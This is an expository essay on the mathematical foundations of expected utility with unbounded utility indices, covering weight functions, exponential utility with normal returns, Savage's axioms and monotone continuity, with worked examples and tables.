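Delbaen and colleagues also prove versions of their theorem for two smaller domains, both of which allow unbounded indices. The first contains all lotteries with a highest and a lowest payoff. The proof applies the argument to each finite interval and joins the resulting indices by giving them the same zero and unit. The second contains every lottery under which a chosen continuous weight function, at least 1 everywhere, has a finite average. The index can then grow no faster than a constant multiple of the weight function. If the weight is the larger of 1 and |x|, the domain contains every lottery with a finite average payoff. The index can then be x but not x²,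 because tail-1 has an average payoff of $2 and an infinite average of x².

Spinu and Wakker derive all three results from Fishburn's theorem by showing that dominance implies his two axioms on these domains. Suppose P is better than a simple lottery Q, but no restriction of P to lower payoffs is better than Q. Then the part of P above any level adds at least a fixed positive amount to U, however small its probability. These upper parts, for a sequence of rising levels, can be combined into one lottery. If the levels rise fast enough, the combined lottery gives the weight function a finite average and so belongs to the domain. By dominance, its value under U would exceed every number, which is impossible.

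The part of tail-1 above $a has probability 1/a² and, on its own, value a², so it contributes exactly 1 whatever a is. Consider a lottery that gives the part above $2 with probability 1/4, the part above $4 with probability 1/16, the part above $8 with probability 1/64, and so on, and otherwise pays $2. Its average payoff is about $3.33, but its first n parts contribute n to its value, for every n. Delbaen and colleagues' tail domain excludes this lottery, because t² times its chance of reaching $t grows without limit. The set of all lotteries with a finite average payoff includes it, so no extension of the tail ranking to that set satisfies dominance and the other axioms.

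Dominance in terms of money does not imply Fishburn's first axiom on every domain (the tail ranking is a counterexample), so deriving the axiom takes extra work. Spinu and Wakker overlooked this in an earlier draft, and Samuel Drapeau, one of the three authors they were commenting on, pointed it out.

Fishburn's theorem is more general, since it applies to outcomes of any kind and to domains that are not defined by a weight function. Delbaen and colleagues' theorem has the advantage of needing only dominance, which is easy to understand and defend. On lotteries with a highest and a lowest payoff, Hosoya's sequential continuity gives the same average formula without assuming that more money is better.

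Adding dominance to the other axioms guarantees expected utility only if probabilities are countably additive. Suppose the outcomes are whole-dollar sums and the domain contains all finitely additive lotteries. Let $x have utility x/(x + 100), and value each lottery by its average utility plus the limit, as t grows, of its chance of paying at least $t. For a countably additive lottery that limit is zero, so the value is the average utility. But a finitely additive lottery can give every whole number probability zero, and then it pays more than any given sum with probability 1. Its average utility is 1 and its value is 2. The ranking satisfies independence, the Archimedean axiom and dominance on the whole domain, but it is not an expected utility ranking.

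Wakker uses an example to explain why he needs conditional monotonicity. The possible outcomes are losses of $1, 50 cents, 33 cents and so on, and gains of $2, $1.50, $1.33 and so on. A finitely additive lottery P is certain to pay one of the gains but gives each of them probability zero, so its payoff is certain to be above $1 by less than any positive amount one names. Its average payoff is $1. Every simple lottery that P dominates consists entirely of losses, because P is certain to pay less than the smallest gain in any simple lottery. Every simple lottery that dominates P has an average above $1. Dominance therefore allows P any value from 0 to 1, and Wakker assigns it one half. A gamble with a one-third chance of losing $1 and a two-thirds chance of winning $2 has an average payoff of $1, so it ranks above P, although every possible payoff of P is better than this gamble. Conditional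 monotonicity excludes that ranking.

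## Exponential utility and normal returns: matching the index to the lotteries allowed

Models in finance often combine the index u(x) = −exp(−bx), where x is a sum of money and the positive number b measures aversion to risk, with normally distributed payoffs. The index never rises above zero, but it is unbounded below, and the payoffs have no minimum. Grandmont's theorem does not cover this model because it requires a bounded index, and Hosoya's does not because it confines payoffs to a finite interval. Expected utility is still finite, because under a normal distribution the probability of a large loss shrinks faster than the exponential fall in utility.

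### An investor with exponential utility

Suppose b is 0.001 per dollar and an investment has an average payoff of $100 with a standard deviation of $200. To find its expected utility, we multiply exp(−bx) by the normal density and integrate. The product is again a normal curve, moved to the left by b times the variance (here $40) and multiplied by a constant. The area under the curve itself is 1, so the constant gives the answer. For an average payoff m and a standard deviation s, the expected utility is

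−exp(−bm + b²s²/2).

In the example, the expected utility is −exp(−0.08), or about −0.92, which is also the utility of a sure $80. In general, the certainty equivalent is m − bs²/2, the average payoff minus a risk premium.

Econ-ARK's lecture notes *Portfolio Choice With CARA Utility* apply the formula to an investor dividing wealth between a safe asset and a risky one. (CARA stands for constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that b does not change with wealth.) If a dollar in the risky asset earns r more on average than a safe dollar, then S dollars there add Sr − bS²s²/2 to the certainty equivalent, where s is now the standard deviation per dollar. The best choice is S = r/(bs²). With r = 5%, s = 20% and b = 0.001, the investor buys $1,250 of the risky asset. S does not depend on total wealth, so Warren Buffett and Homer Simpson should hold the same dollar amount of the risky asset, a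 result the notes describe as implausible.

### A loss with a finite average and infinitely bad utility

The calculation depends on the normal distribution. From here on we measure money in thousands of dollars, so the same investor has b = 1. Suppose the investor's loss is instead exponentially distributed with an average of 1, so the chance of losing more than L is exp(−L). The investor loses more than $1,000 about 37% of the time and more than $10,000 about once in 22,000 times. The disutility of losing L is exp(L), which exactly offsets the falling probability. Each further $1,000 of possible loss therefore contributes −1 to expected utility, which makes the total minus infinity.

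An insurer who capped the loss would make expected utility finite, but the value would depend on the cap.

| Largest possible loss | Expected utility | What the investor would pay to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | −11 | $2,398 |
| $1 million | −1,001 | $6,909 |
| $1 billion | −1,000,001 | $13,816 |
| no limit | minus infinity | any sum |

If the investor is even slightly less risk-averse, so that b is less than 1, expected utility is finite and equals −1/(1 − b). An investor with b = 0.5 would pay up to $1,386 to avoid the uncapped risk.

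This loss is an example from Dillenberger and Krishna's 2014 paper *Expected Utility without Bounds*, which uses it against a claim in the finance textbook by Chi-fu Huang and Robert Litzenberger. A lottery with a finite average payoff can have an expected utility of minus infinity for a risk-averse person. A risk-averse index is concave, so it lies below a straight line. This keeps the lottery's expected utility from being infinitely high but doesn't limit how low it can be.

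A domain of only normal lotteries is too narrow. An even mixture of two normal lotteries with different averages is not normal, so the domain is not closed under mixing, and independence has almost nothing to apply to. Choices among normal lotteries also fail to identify the index. Someone who ranks every lottery by its average minus half its variance makes the same choices among them as the investor with b = 1. That person would turn down a free 1% chance of $1 million, since in thousands of dollars the average payoff is 10 and half the variance is 4,950, while the exponential investor would accept. Only non-normal lotteries distinguish the two, so the domain must include some of them, though not all.

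### Choosing a weight function

In *Stochastic Finance*, the textbook that also supplied the tail ranking, Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied give a general method for drawing this line, under the heading *Von Neumann–Morgenstern representation*. The method starts with a *weight function* g, a continuous function of the outcome that is at least 1 everywhere, and uses it three times.

- The domain contains every lottery under which g has a finite average. This set is closed under mixing.
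- The index u may grow no faster than g, so u/g must be bounded. We can call such an index *bounded relative to g*.
- Lotteries *converge under g* if the average of every continuous function that is bounded relative to g approaches its average under the limit.

By the theorem, a complete and transitive preference on that domain satisfies independence and is continuous with respect to convergence under g if and only if it ranks lotteries by the average of a continuous index that is bounded relative to g. If g is 1 everywhere, this is Grandmont's theorem.

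Convergence under g is stricter than weak convergence because the averages of more functions must converge. *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures* (2012) includes a test for it. Lotteries converge under g exactly when they converge weakly and the average of g also converges. By this test, the tickets that pay 2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars with probability 2⁻ⁿ do not converge to a sure $0 under g. If g is the larger of 1 and |x|, with x in dollars, its average is close to 3 under ticket n but 1 under a sure $0. Someone who ranks lotteries by average payoff can therefore value every ticket at $2 and a sure $0 at nothing without a discontinuity.

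Claus, Krätschmer and Schultz (2016), in *Weak continuity of risk functionals with applications to stochastic programming*, determine when the stricter notion makes no difference. They study decisions based on estimated probabilities, where a small error in the estimate should not greatly change the best decision. The two notions coincide on a set of lotteries exactly when, near each member of the set, the far tails contribute uniformly little to the average of g. A common limit on a higher moment is enough to ensure this. For example, if no lottery in the set has an average of x² above some fixed number, weak convergence implies convergence under the larger of 1 and |x|. The growing-prize tickets exceed every such limit, since their average of x² doubles from each ticket to the next.

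The exponential investor also satisfies weak continuity when only normal lotteries are allowed. A sequence of normal lotteries converges weakly to another only if the means and variances converge, and then the certainty equivalents m − bs²/2 converge too.

### Dividing by the weight

One half of the theorem is immediate. Ranking lotteries by their average u satisfies independence, and if u is continuous and bounded relative to g, that average converges by definition whenever the lotteries converge under g.

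For the other half, suppose the preference satisfies the two conditions. Continuity here implies the Archimedean axiom by the same argument as for weak continuity. The axioms then give an affine U, which extends to a linear function on signed measures.

Dillenberger and Krishna's short proof reduces what remains to the bounded case. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by the value of g there and divides every function by g, which leaves averages unchanged. Functions bounded relative to g become bounded functions, so convergence under g becomes ordinary weak convergence of the rescaled measures. U is continuous under this convergence, and the duality argument behind Grandmont's theorem represents it as the integral of some bounded continuous function h over the rescaled measure. Undoing the change gives u = h × g, which is continuous and bounded relative to g.

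For example, if a person ranks lotteries by average payoff and the weight g(x) is the larger of 1 and |x|, with x in dollars, then h(x) = x/g(x). An even chance of $0 or $10 has rescaled masses of 0.5 at $0 and 5 at $10. Since h is 0 at $0 and 1 at $10, the integral is 0.5 × 0 + 5 × 1 = 5, which is the average payoff.

The rescaled masses add up to 5.5, so they are not probabilities. Dividing them by 5.5 would give a lottery again, but we could not apply Grandmont's theorem directly to lotteries transformed this way, because the divisor differs between lotteries. The even mixture of $0 and $10 would become a lottery that pays $10 with probability 10/11, while the sure $0 and the sure $10 would stay the same. Mixture proportions would not be preserved, and a preference that satisfied independence before the change would generally violate it afterwards. The proof avoids this problem by using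 signed measures, which need not add up to 1. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński also use signed measures in their geometric proof of the theorem.

### Four weights

The choice of g determines which exponential indices the theorem allows and which risks the investor must be able to rank. The table, again in thousands of dollars, compares four weights.

| Weight g(x) | Indices −exp(−bx) allowed | Normal lotteries in the domain | Exponential loss with average 1 |
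|---|---|---|---|
| the larger of 1 and \|x\| | none | all | in the domain |
| exp(a\|x\|) | those with b ≤ a | all | in the domain only if a < 1 |
| exp(\|x\|^1.5) | all | all | excluded |
| exp(exp(\|x\|)) | all | none | excluded |

The first weight suits an investor who ranks by average payoff, but an exponential index outgrows it.

For the second, a loss of L has disutility exp(bL) and weight exp(aL). Their ratio, exp((b − a)L), stays bounded as L grows only if b ≤ a. Dillenberger and Krishna's text is inconsistent about this condition, but it follows from the ratio. An investor with b = 1 therefore needs a weight with a ≥ 1, and every such weight excludes the infinitely bad loss, so that loss can no longer cause a contradiction.

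If a is too small, an investor with exponential utility can violate continuity. Suppose gamble n loses n thousand dollars with probability exp(−n) and otherwise pays nothing. An investor with b = 1 gives these gambles an expected utility close to −2, compared with −1 for no gamble. The average of exp(a|x|) is close to 1 + exp((a − 1)n). If a is below 1, this average approaches 1, its value at a sure $0, so the gambles converge to a sure $0. Their expected utility stays near −2 instead of approaching −1, so the investor's preferences violate continuity. If a equals 1, the average approaches 2, and if a is above 1, it grows without limit. In both cases the gambles do not converge to a sure $0, so this sequence gives no violation.

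The third weight covers the whole standard model, with every degree of exponential risk aversion and every normal lottery. Any power strictly between 1 and 2 would work in place of 1.5, because |x| raised to that power grows faster than every multiple of |x| but more slowly than the x² in the normal density. Such a weight excludes more lotteries than it needs to, though. It rules out every exponentially distributed loss, even one with an average of $10, which the investor with b = 1 would pay about $10.05 to avoid. The double exponential in the last row grows so fast that it excludes even normal lotteries, but it admits every lottery with a highest and a lowest payoff, and a very wide range of indices.

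A weight may also treat gains and losses differently. An exponential index is bounded above, so the weight doesn't need to grow with gains. If we use exp(a|x|) for losses and 1 for gains, the indices with b ≤ a remain allowed, and the domain now includes every lottery without losses, including the St. Petersburg gamble. The investor with b = 1 values a ticket for that gamble at only about $10, because very large prizes give them little more utility than moderately large ones.

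### Does the weight assume what it is meant to test?

Hosoya objects that this kind of convergence depends on the preference it is meant to test. For any continuous index u, one can choose a weight function g that u does not outgrow, such as g = 1 + |u|. By Dillenberger and Krishna's theorem, the preference is then continuous with respect to convergence under g, provided that the domain contains only lotteries with a finite average of g. But because g is built from u, the standard of continuity depends on the preference. Hosoya concludes that, without some additional assumption, the theorem is hard to use as an axiomatic account of when an index is continuous.

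For example, if an economist fixes the weight exp(|x|), an investor with b = 2 has discontinuous preferences, even though the investor's index is smooth. The same preferences are continuous under the weight exp(2|x|). By choosing exp(|x|), the economist has in effect ruled out any b above 1 before observing any choices.

Hosoya's own condition has an advantage here, since the same sequence of intervals works for every continuous index on sums of money. No single weight function g works for all of them, because the index x × g(x) is continuous and grows faster than g.

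Dillenberger and Krishna maintain that the index and the notion of convergence must be chosen together. The best argument for their position does not involve convergence. Suppose the investor must rank every lottery under which g has a finite expected value, but |u|/g is unbounded. Then there are outcomes x₁, x₂, … at which u always has the same sign and |u(xₙ)| ≥ 4ⁿg(xₙ). A lottery that gives each xₙ with probability 2⁻ⁿ/g(xₙ), and otherwise some fixed outcome, has a finite expected value of g, so the investor must rank it. But each xₙ contributes at least 2ⁿ in absolute value to the lottery's expected utility, so the total is infinite.

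The limit on the growth of u therefore follows from the domain. Continuity adds only that u cannot jump, and Spinu and Wakker derive the same growth limit on the same domain using dominance instead of continuity. An economist who fixes exp(|x|) as the weight requires people to rank every lottery whose tails are thin enough for exp(|x|) to have a finite expectation. An investor with b = 2 cannot rank all of these lotteries by a finite expected utility, whether or not continuity is assumed.

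This also suggests that a modeller can avoid most of the circularity by first deciding which risks people face, say all normally distributed ones, then choosing a weight that admits them, and only then considering preferences. The third weight in the table comes from this kind of reasoning. The dependence Hosoya describes arises when the modeller starts with an index and looks for a weight to fit it. His theorem needs no weight, but it does not cover normal lotteries. Wakker's truncation-continuity also needs no weight and does admit normal distributions, but each person's domain then depends on their preferences.

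### Hedges that almost work

Financial economists often use another standard of closeness, convergence *in mean square*. Payoffs converge to a target in this sense if their squared difference from it, averaged across states, shrinks to zero. Traders who try to reproduce a payoff by trading other assets usually measure their error this way, and as that error shrinks to zero, the hedge should presumably become almost as good as the payoff itself.

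It may not be for an investor with exponential utility. Suppose the target is a sure $0 and the hedge misses it by the losses in the sequence above.

| Possible loss | Chance of the loss | Root-mean-square error | What the investor (b = 1) would pay to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 22,026 | $67 | $693 |
| $20,000 | 1 in 485 million | 91 cents | $693 |
| $30,000 | 1 in 10.7 trillion | about 1 cent | $693 |

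The investor's loss in expected utility can persist even as the mean-square error goes to zero. Dybvig and Li (2024) show in *Approximate utility* that an index avoids this problem, making expected utility continuous in mean square, if and only if it lies between two quadratic functions. An exponential index falls below every quadratic as losses grow, so it fails. Among the common indices they examine, only the linear and quadratic ones pass when payoffs have no lower limit, along with some members of the SAHARA family, in which risk aversion peaks at one level of wealth and declines on both sides.

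The weight function 1 + x² would impose the quadratic limit. Its domain is the set of lotteries with finite variance, which includes an exponentially distributed loss with mean 1. Requiring every finite-variance lottery to have a finite value therefore rules out the exponential index, even without considering hedging.

Continuity in mean square is a restrictive requirement for modeling risk aversion. A linear index is risk-neutral. A quadratic index such as x − 0.01x², with x in thousands of dollars, is risk-averse but peaks at $50,000, beyond which the person prefers less money to more. Most economists would find this harder to accept than a hedge whose price does not converge. The requirement makes sense for an institution that has decided to judge its errors by their variance, but it is a poor test of whether a person's preferences are reasonable.

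If no allowed lottery can lose more than a fixed amount M, exponential utility lies between −exp(bM) and 0. It is then bounded and continuous on the possible outcomes, so Grandmont's theorem covers it without a weight function. Econ-ARK's notes call the assumption of normal returns "highly implausible" for a related reason. A normally distributed return gives every share some chance of costing its owner more than the purchase price, which limited liability rules out. The notes treat *lognormal* returns, whose logarithm is normally distributed, as a better assumption because they can never take a share's value below zero.

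With lognormal returns, however, exponential utility fails for short sales. A short seller borrows a share, sells it now, and has to buy it back later at whatever it then costs. A lognormal price has no upper limit, and its upper tail is fatter than that of any exponential distribution. The expected utility of a short sale is therefore minus infinity for every exponential investor, however small b is and however few shares are sold. With normal returns, the same investor's expected utility would be finite for a short sale of any size. Economists usually pair lognormal returns with power utility instead, which is unbounded below as wealth approaches zero rather than minus infinity.

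## Savage's acts and monotone continuity: bounded utility when probabilities are not given

The weights and truncations discussed so far apply to lotteries with known probabilities. Few real decisions have these. Nobody can look up the probability that a particular start-up will fail or that a war will close a shipping route. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives both probabilities and utilities from choices alone. His axioms also imply that utility is bounded, although he did not realise this when he wrote them.

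### Seven axioms about acts

In Savage's theory, people choose between *acts*, which are functions that assign an outcome to every state of the world. An *event* is a set of states. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, gives a wet coat in every state where it rains and a free hand in every other state. Savage requires a person to rank all such functions, including those that nobody could carry out, and he imposes seven axioms on the ranking.

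- P1. The preference is complete and transitive.
- P2, the *sure-thing principle*. If two acts agree on some event, their ranking does not depend on what they give there.
- P3. If one outcome is better than another, it is also better given any event that the person considers possible.
- P4. Which of two events a person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5. Some outcome is better than some other.
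- P6. If f is better than g, and c is any outcome, one can divide the states into finitely many events so that f stays better than g when we change either act to c on any single one of them.
- P7. If f is at least as good as each outcome that g could give, taken as a sure thing, then f is at least as good as g. The same holds with "at most as good", and also given any event.

P2 lets us define "better given an event". To compare two acts given rain, we make them agree in all dry states and see which one the person prefers.

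We infer a person's probabilities from the bets they prefer. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than if it snows thinks rain is more probable than snow, and P4 ensures that changing the prize would not change the answer. P6 lets us turn such comparisons into numbers by dividing the states into, say, 1,000 events of almost equal probability. If 137 of them together are no more probable than rain but 138 are, the person's probability of rain is about 13.7%. Finer divisions give closer estimates. The resulting probability is unique and finitely additive, but it need not be countably additive.

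A *simple act* is an act with finitely many outcomes. P1 to P6 give a utility index u, and the person prefers the simple act with the higher average of u, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for simple lotteries.

P7 extends this to acts with infinitely many outcomes. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, saw "no serious objection" to assuming that people rank such acts by expected utility, but he preferred a condition that concerns only consistency between decisions. With P7 he proved that the expected utility formula holds for *bounded acts*, those whose utilities lie between two fixed numbers with probability one. He did not extend the result to unbounded acts because he did not find them interesting enough.

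In 1970 Peter Fishburn published a proof that P1 to P7 imply a bounded utility index. Savage added a footnote to his second edition saying that he and Fishburn had discovered this "to my surprise".

### Two tickets that cannot both obey the axioms

Suppose a person with utility index u(x) = x is offered two tickets whose prizes depend on tosses of a fair coin. Ticket f is the St. Petersburg gamble, and ticket f′ is the same gamble with one prize increased.

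| First head on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f pays | $2 | $4 | $8 | $16 | $32 |
| f′ pays | $3 | $4 | $8 | $16 | $32 |

1. Let fₙ be the truncation of f that pays nothing if the first n tosses are all tails. On that event every prize of f is better than $0, so by P7 f is at least as good as $0 there. By P2, f is then at least as good as fₙ as a whole. Since fₙ is a simple act with an average of n dollars, f is better than every sure sum below n dollars. This works for every n, so f is better than every sure sum.
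2. The two tickets differ only if the first toss lands heads, and there f′ pays a dollar more. By P2 and P3, f′ is better than f.
3. Every prize of f′ is a sure sum, so f is better than each of them. By P7, f is at least as good as f′, which contradicts step 2.

The same contradiction arises for any index that is unbounded above. P6 guarantees a sequence of mutually exclusive events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and we assign them outcomes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the index is unbounded below, we use worse and worse outcomes and the other half of P7.

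Savage came close to this result in 1954, when he proved a lemma that two acts are equally good if both are better than every outcome. The forum essay *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* calls this lemma the key to Fishburn's proof. Savage also considered assuming that utility is bounded but decided against it, because statisticians often use penalties proportional to the square of an error, which have no upper limit. He thought that no real penalty grows that way for very large errors, but that such errors are usually too improbable for the simplification to matter. His axioms turned out to rule out unbounded penalties.

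Later authors have weakened or dropped some of Savage's axioms, but utility must still be bounded. Fishburn's version of P7 applies only when f is strictly better than each of g's outcomes, as in step 3. Wakker (2020), in *Fishburn's (1970) P7 Implies Savage's (1954) P7*, proves that this weaker version is enough and reports that Hartmann found P3 to be redundant.

### Monotone continuity

Savage's axioms allow probabilities that are only finitely additive. Economists who want countable additivity usually add *monotone continuity*. Kenneth Arrow stated it in 1970 and credited the idea to Villegas, who in 1964 had used a version for comparing events.

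A *vanishing sequence* is a sequence of events E₁, E₂, … in which each event contains the next and no state belongs to all of them. An example is "no head in the first n tosses", if we set aside the single state in which heads never comes up. A preference satisfies monotone continuity if, whenever a is better than b, c is an outcome and E₁, E₂, … is a vanishing sequence, both of these hold for every large enough i:

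- a changed to c on Eᵢ is still better than b;
- a is still better than b changed to c on Eᵢ.

P6 also concerns changes on small events, but it requires only that some finite division of the states exists for which changing an act on any one part preserves a strict preference. Monotone continuity requires the preference to survive changes on all sufficiently late events in every vanishing sequence.

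On simple acts, monotone continuity is equivalent to countable additivity of the person's probability P. The argument starts from the fact that P is countably additive exactly when the probabilities of the events in every vanishing sequence shrink to zero. If A₁, A₂, … are mutually exclusive events, the parts of their union outside the first n events form a vanishing sequence as n grows. The nth part has probability P(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ …) − [P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ)].

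Suppose P is countably additive and a is a simple act. Changing a to c on Eᵢ alters its average utility by at most P(Eᵢ) times the largest utility difference between c and any outcome of a. That difference is finite because a has finitely many outcomes, so the change shrinks to zero as P(Eᵢ) does, and for large enough i it cannot reverse a strict preference.

Conversely, suppose P is not countably additive. Then there is a vanishing sequence of events Eᵢ whose probabilities are all above some positive number δ. Let a be a sure $1, and let b pay $1 except on an event of probability δ/2, where it pays nothing. The person prefers a to b. But if we change a to pay $0 on Eᵢ, it pays nothing with probability above δ, so it is worse than b for every i, which violates monotone continuity.

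For example, suppose a person believes that someone has picked a positive whole number "at random". The share of even numbers among the first n numbers approaches 1/2 as n grows, so the person gives "even" a probability of 1/2. Likewise, the person gives "multiple of ten" a probability of 1/10 and each single number a probability of zero. There is a finitely additive probability, defined on all sets of positive whole numbers, that has these values. The events "at least i" form a vanishing sequence, yet each has probability 1.

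This person prefers a sure $1 to a bet that pays $1 if the number is even. Now suppose we replace the sure dollar with a ticket that pays $1 only if the number is below a trillion. They value this ticket at nothing and prefer the bet on even numbers, however high we raise the limit. If the person ranks acts by the average of a bounded index under this probability, they satisfy all seven of Savage's axioms, so those axioms do not imply monotone continuity.

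Savage uses the same probability to show that P7 does not follow from P1 to P6. The outcomes are the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and the value of an act is its average plus the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of its chance of giving at least 1 − ε. Act f gives 0 if the number picked is odd and 1 − 1/n if it is an even number n. Its average and the extra term are both 1/2, so its value is 1, which is higher than the value of any sure outcome. Raising every outcome of f below 3/4 to 3/4 gives an act g with value 1.375. Since f is better than each outcome of g, P7 requires f to be at least as good as g, but g has the higher value. The conflict has the same form as the one between the two tickets, although here the index is bounded.

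If the probability is countably additive, the extra term is always zero, because no outcome reaches 1. Savage therefore guessed that a countably additive theory would need little or nothing like P7. Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, replies that countable additivity alone does not extend expected utility from simple acts to all acts. The earlier ranking that added a tail term to the average of x/(x + 100) is an example, since it used only countably additive lotteries. Countable additivity corresponds to monotone continuity for simple acts, and the tail term affects only acts with infinitely many outcomes.

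### Should probabilities be countably additive?

Savage preferred to treat countable additivity "as a special hypothesis in certain contexts". Liu examines two arguments for leaving it out.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti wanted to allow the belief that every whole number is equally likely, which no countably additive probability can represent. Liu doubts that rationality requires anyone to allow for this belief, and points out that Savage avoided assuming that the states divide into equally probable events.

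Savage's other argument is set-theoretic. He wanted to assign a probability to every set of states. But if the states are the numbers between 0 and 1, and each interval's probability is its length, then no countably additive probability is defined on all sets, given the usual axioms of set theory and the continuum hypothesis. Liu replies that whether such a probability exists depends on the axioms of set theory, and that decision theorists do not need the sets that cause the difficulty. Savage conceded that his theory would work just as well with a smaller collection of events, so long as it is closed under countable unions. From here on, "all acts" means all acts measurable with respect to such a collection.

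Liu also retells an example by Ernest Adams in which a probability that is only finitely additive leads to a sure loss. A person gives each positive whole number n a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and these probabilities add up to only one half. Bet n pays 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars for certain but costs 80 cents if the number is n. The first bet pays 25 cents and has an expected cost of 20 cents, and the ratio is the same for every later bet. Someone who takes all the bets collects 50 cents and pays 80 cents whatever the number is, for a loss of 30 cents.

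Defenders of finite additivity answer that nobody has to accept infinitely many bets. Liu finds this appeal to realism odd, because the theory already assumes people with unlimited powers of deduction. The reply still has some force, because Adams's example assumes that a person who accepts each bet must accept the whole collection, which is close to the assumption in dispute.

Combining monotone continuity with P6 also requires uncountably many states, such as the set of all infinite sequences of coin tosses. P6 implies that every single state has probability zero, so if there were only countably many states, countable additivity would make their total probability zero instead of one. *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms* (Mackenzie 2019) avoids this restriction by replacing the requirement that the state space can be finely divided with weaker conditions. Together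 with monotone continuity, these conditions give a unique countably additive probability even if some events cannot be divided further.

### The same axiom with and without the bound

Applied to all acts, monotone continuity forces a bounded index without any help from P7. Take the two tickets again, with u(x) = x, and let Eₙ be the event that the first n tosses are all tails. (The state in which heads never comes up can count as a head on the first toss, so that the events vanish.)

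1. Ticket f is at least as good as each of its truncations. If some truncation fₘ were better than f, monotone continuity would make fₘ better than f changed to $0 on Eₙ, for every large n. But f changed in this way is fₙ, which has a higher average than fₘ once n is larger than m. So f is at least as good as every truncation, and therefore better than every simple act.
2. Ticket f′ is better than f, by P2 and P3 as before.
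3. By monotone continuity, f′ changed to $0 on Eₙ is still better than f for some large n. But this truncated ticket is a simple act with an average of only n + 0.5 dollars, and f is better than every simple act.

An unbounded index is compatible with monotone continuity if the domain is smaller. Let P be countably additive, let the domain consist of all acts whose expected absolute utility is finite, and let the person rank these acts by expected utility. Changing an act a to c on Eᵢ adds u(c)P(Eᵢ) to its expected utility and removes whatever a contributed on Eᵢ. The added term shrinks to zero.

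This loss shrinks too. Because the average is finite, we can choose K large enough that outcomes with utilities beyond K in either direction contribute as little as we like, say less than 0.01. The other outcomes contribute at most K × P(Eᵢ) on Eᵢ, which shrinks to zero as i grows. The total change therefore becomes as small as we like, and no strict preference reverses for large enough i. The argument fails for the St. Petersburg gamble because the prizes after toss n contribute an infinite amount for every n.

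So the same axiom holds with u(x) = x on this domain but forces a bounded index on the domain of all acts, because there the preference must also rank acts like f.

On the smaller domain, monotone continuity also implies that the value U of an act equals its average utility, provided that U is real-valued and agrees with expected utility on simple acts. The proof is similar to the one for truncation-continuity. Suppose the outcomes of an act g can be listed, like the prizes of a coin-tossing game, and let Eₙ be the event that g gives an outcome beyond the nth on the list. If U(g) were above g's average utility, g would be better than some simple act with a value between U(g) and that average. By monotone continuity, g changed to a fixed outcome on Eₙ would still be better than that simple act for all large enough n. This is impossible because the changed act is simple and its average utility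 approaches that of g. The same argument with the preferences reversed shows that U(g) cannot be below the average.

The ranking with the added tail term fails this test, because replacing tail-1's payoffs above $n with $0 reverses the preference between tail-1 and a sure $10, however large n is. For acts whose outcomes form a continuum, we still need a form of dominance to justify rounding the outcomes.

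In 2010 Igor Kopylov replaced both P6 and P7 with a modified version of monotone continuity, in a theory that allows acts with unbounded range. Wakker remarked in 1993 that, for countably additive probabilities, monotone continuity also implies truncation-continuity.

### Which requirement to give up

Wakker's own theorem for acts does not need countable additivity. Its domain contains all simple acts and any further acts the modeller chooses, provided that it also contains enough of their truncations. P1, P4 and P5 apply as Savage wrote them, while P2, P3 and P6 need to hold only for simple acts. The other three conditions, restated from Wakker's theorem for lotteries, are conditional monotonicity, which replaces P7, truncation-continuity, and the requirement that every act is exactly as good as some simple act. The person then ranks all acts in the domain by a finite expected utility, and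 the index may be unbounded.

For example, the state could be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the outcomes could be all sums of money, with u(x) = x. We can then add any acts with a finite average payoff, including acts whose payoffs are normally distributed.

Wakker concludes that the main flaw in Savage's system is the requirement to rank all acts, since Savage's other postulates, including P6 and P7, all hold in Wakker's theorem. Fishburn's extension of Anscombe and Aumann's theory supports this diagnosis. According to Wakker, it also assumes that a person ranks all acts, and it implies a bounded index whenever the states divide into infinitely many events of positive probability. If there are only finitely many states, every act is simple and the index need not be bounded.

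Other writers blame P7. In a comment on *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, a reader considers two St. Petersburg tickets, one sold for $1 and the other for $2. The $2 ticket is better than any single payout from the $1 ticket, so P7 makes it at least as good as the $1 ticket. Yet the $1 ticket leaves its holder a dollar richer in every state. The essay itself notes that anyone who dislikes the bound can drop P7, since P1 to P6 are enough for finite gambles and a bookmaker limited to such gambles could not exploit the omission.

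Weakening P7 is not enough, however, if the person must still rank all acts. Suppose we keep only the part of P7 used in step 1 of the two-ticket proof, which compares an act with a sure outcome worse than all of the act's own outcomes. Since f′ is better than f, P6 requires that we can divide the states into finitely many parts so that f′ stays better than f when we change it to $0 on any one part. The average of f′ is infinite, so at least one of the finitely many parts contributes an infinite amount. Changing f′ to $0 there loses more than any finite sum, but f′ was better than f by only 50 cents. The changed ticket is therefore worse than f, and P6 fails.

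The same reader also distrusts P6, because axioms of this kind cause trouble with tiny chances of enormous prizes. But limiting P6 to simple acts would not help either, since the two-ticket proof needs it only for those. With an unbounded index and all acts in the domain, the full P7 is inconsistent even with this limited P6, and the weakened P7 is inconsistent with the full P6. On Wakker's domain all these axioms hold together, which is the best reason to accept his diagnosis.

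The forum essay *Utility need not be bounded* takes a similar view and proposes axioms, weaker than Savage's, that allow an unbounded index. The St. Petersburg gamble remains as a "second-class" act of infinite utility, but the axioms exclude wilder gambles, such as one that reverses the sign of every other prize. The essay compares the excluded gambles to functions that have no integral, noting that the sine function has none over the whole line and nobody concludes from this that the real numbers must be bounded.

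A commenter objects that some people do give these gambles a chance of being real and have preferences about them, so excluding them is like escaping Arrow's theorem on voting by ignoring the awkward elections. The essay's author answers that such preferences can't satisfy all of Savage's axioms anyway. That is true if the person's utility index is unbounded, but the commenter's index is bounded, and a person with a bounded index can rank every act without violating any axiom. The disagreement is then about what the person values, which no axiom about the domain can settle.

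The author also mentions the theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which allows an unbounded utility index but no prospect of infinite utility. In that theory a person ranks only the prospects that their world contains, whereas Savage's theory lets a theorist construct new gambles at will.

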